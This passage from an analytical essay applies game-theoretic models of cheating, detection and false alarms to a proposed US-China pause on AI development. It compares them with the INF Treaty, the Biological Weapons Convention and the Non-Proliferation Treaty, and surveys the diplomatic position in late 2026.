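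The risk that a company breaks the agreement in an honest country would make honesty less rewarding, much as false alarms do. With a 10% false alarm rate, monitors needed a 39% chance of detection to deter cheating. If there were also a 10% chance of a company breach, and monitors caught companies as often as governments, they would need 41%. With a 30% chance of a company breach, they would need 46%. These increases are modest, but they leave out companies' influence on what their governments will sign. Companies with a great deal to lose can lobby for a smaller win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home.

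Adding countries has larger effects. If each member independently has a 5% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 10% with two members and 40% with ten. At a false alarm rate of 10% per member, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 19% to 65%. Each member may also hope that another will respond to cheating so that it doesn't have to. But more countries can also watch for cheating. If four intelligence services each had an independent 10% chance of finding a hidden programme, their combined chance would be 34%, slightly more than the running example requires.

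### Violations too small to punish

In the running example, the threat to restart development is credible because being fully deceived is worse than racing. But a small violation can do less harm than a renewed race would. If the cheat's gain and the other side's loss both grow in proportion to the size of the violation, the wronged country prefers continuing the pause to racing again until the violation reaches 79% of full size. A cheat that stopped just short of that point could gain 0.55 out of a possible 0.7, even if everyone knew exactly what it had done.

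Unclear rules make small breaches easier to excuse, because the accused country can say it read the treaty differently. An agreement would therefore need smaller penalties for smaller breaches, such as suspending some of the cheating country's access to shared technology, as well as the threat to end the pause.

### Three treaties

In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The models would have predicted compliance. Because the ban was complete, any such missile that inspectors found outside the agreed destruction process was a violation. Inspectors could visit declared sites at short notice, and each side permanently monitored the gates of one of the other's missile plants. Neither country had much to gain by cheating, because both had plenty of other nuclear weapons. By 1991 they had destroyed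 2,692 missiles.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. A detection model would predict more cheating after inspections end, though one case is not enough to show that this was the cause. The models fit the American response less well, since the United States withdrew five years after its public accusation. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the banned kinds. A model with only two countries would leave out that reason for withdrawing.

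The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and had no inspections, so under the models, any member that valued the weapons would be expected to cheat. The Soviet Union did cheat, expanding its programme behind Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and caused at least 66 deaths, which the government blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

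Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of adversaries restraining themselves because they recognised a shared danger. That description fits the United States better than the Soviet Union. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use. The United States wanted to comply whatever the Soviet Union did, while the Soviet Union wanted to cheat. The United States did not restart its offensive programme after the Sverdlovsk leak, so the Soviet Union had little to fear from suspicion alone.

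The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, trades help with nuclear energy for restraint, as in Stafford and Trager's model. Models of shared technology predict that such a reward encourages restraint but can also help a member prepare to cheat. Both happened. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and nearly every country has joined the treaty. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

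It is unclear from the record how much of the restraint came from the exchange. Many members never wanted nuclear weapons, and others, such as Japan and West Germany, relied on American protection. After Iraq's violations, the International Atomic Energy Agency gained broader inspection powers in countries that agreed to them. The parties to a treaty can therefore improve monitoring after a failure, whereas in most of the models the chance of detection is fixed at the start. The parties to an AI agreement might not have time to make such improvements if the first undetected violation were decisive.

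### Experiments and games

Researchers cannot run a trial AI treaty between governments, so they run experiments with volunteers. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, volunteers cooperated much less than the theory of reassurance predicted. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that falling behind in a race over many rounds pushed players towards unsafe choices. If governments behave similarly, one that is behind may be more tempted to cheat than its payoffs suggest.

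Role-playing games include more of the politics than the models do. In Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies while facilitators decide how the technology responds to their choices. In 2024, facilitators looking back on 43 games reported that races destabilised the simulated world and that cooperation between rivals was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These observations don't come from a controlled comparison, and the facilitators' assumptions about AI shaped every outcome.

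Such exercises can show where people depart from the rational play a model assumes, or reveal a move its designers overlooked. They cannot supply the missing payoffs, because the organisers decide how likely disaster is and the players do not have to live with the results.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

The United States and China have still announced no limits on AI development. In September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a Chinese official's statement that the countries' first AI dialogue took place within trade consultations. Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said further talks were meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The presidents' Washington summit that month set up the incident channel but produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

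In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his remarks and added that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

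The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their public positions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

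These steps fit Fearon's prediction that governments will choose commitments they do not need to enforce. An incident channel does not require either side to give up any capability, so a country would gain little by breaking the arrangement, except perhaps by hiding an embarrassing accident. The military promise is more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because outsiders would struggle to tell whether an officer had made a decision or only approved what a machine proposed. It will probably hold only where each military wants to keep it anyway.

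Inspections face opposition from both the United States and China. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Methods that check computing work without revealing its contents might ease China's objection, but they would not give the United States a reason to want a treaty.

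Disputes over chips are another obstacle. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the United States and China still disagreed over AI chips and export controls after Trump and Xi met, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw new American chip restrictions as a threat to the improved relations. If a treaty required China to declare all its chips, China would have to reveal any it had obtained in breach of the export controls.

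### Do the governments see these payoffs?

The running example assumes both governments prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Trump's statements suggest that he may not. An American president who thought a race was no riskier than a pause (10% in the example) would prefer to race if he expected to win more than two-thirds of the strategic control. If he put the risk of a race at 20%, he would need to expect more than 78%. At the 40% Gan assumes, no share would be large enough. A government that is confident of winning and sees little danger in a race is therefore in a Deadlock, and better inspections would not change its mind.

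Public statements are weak evidence of such beliefs, because a government that wanted a treaty might also begin by rejecting one. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaints about domestic constraints the natural way to open a tough negotiation. Historians have the same difficulty with the 1950s. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get, but Fearon thinks leaders such as Dulles were holding out for better terms. Both readings remain plausible even with access to the archives, so a few months of statements about AI cannot settle the matter.

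Fearon sees this as a general weakness of two-by-two games. The theory doesn't specify how to rank the outcomes, so most of an analyst's argument is about which payoffs to choose. The choice matters here because shared testing, which the governments have discussed, would help only under some payoffs. Testing could move a government out of a Deadlock by convincing it that the danger was real, but it would do little if the government already accepted the danger and was waiting for the other side to concede.

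### What a simple model can still do

Abraham and colleagues accept that their model leaves out additional states and unequal payoffs, among other things. They offer it as a way to separate the risks that come from the technology itself from those that come from incentives, which cooperation could reduce. Even without predicting a treaty, a model can help identify a necessary condition for an agreement, such as that a country tempted to cheat must face some chance of detection and some unwelcome response. An agreement that doesn't meet this condition is in trouble even if the diplomats get along well, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the Senate will approve the agreement.

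This argument defends the conditions well, but it defends the numbers attached to them less well, because the 32% detection requirement applies only to a government with the running example's payoffs. The United States, for example, did not want biological weapons, so it kept its promise on them without any inspectors.

The models may also exaggerate the temptation to cheat by leaving out the political penalty for breaking a promise. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise. Putnam points out that Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did, so he had every opportunity to back out, yet he kept his promise. In the running example, a political penalty of 0.7 would be enough to remove the temptation. But Carter could not have broken his promise in secret, and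 a government running a hidden AI programme would face the penalty only if somebody found out.
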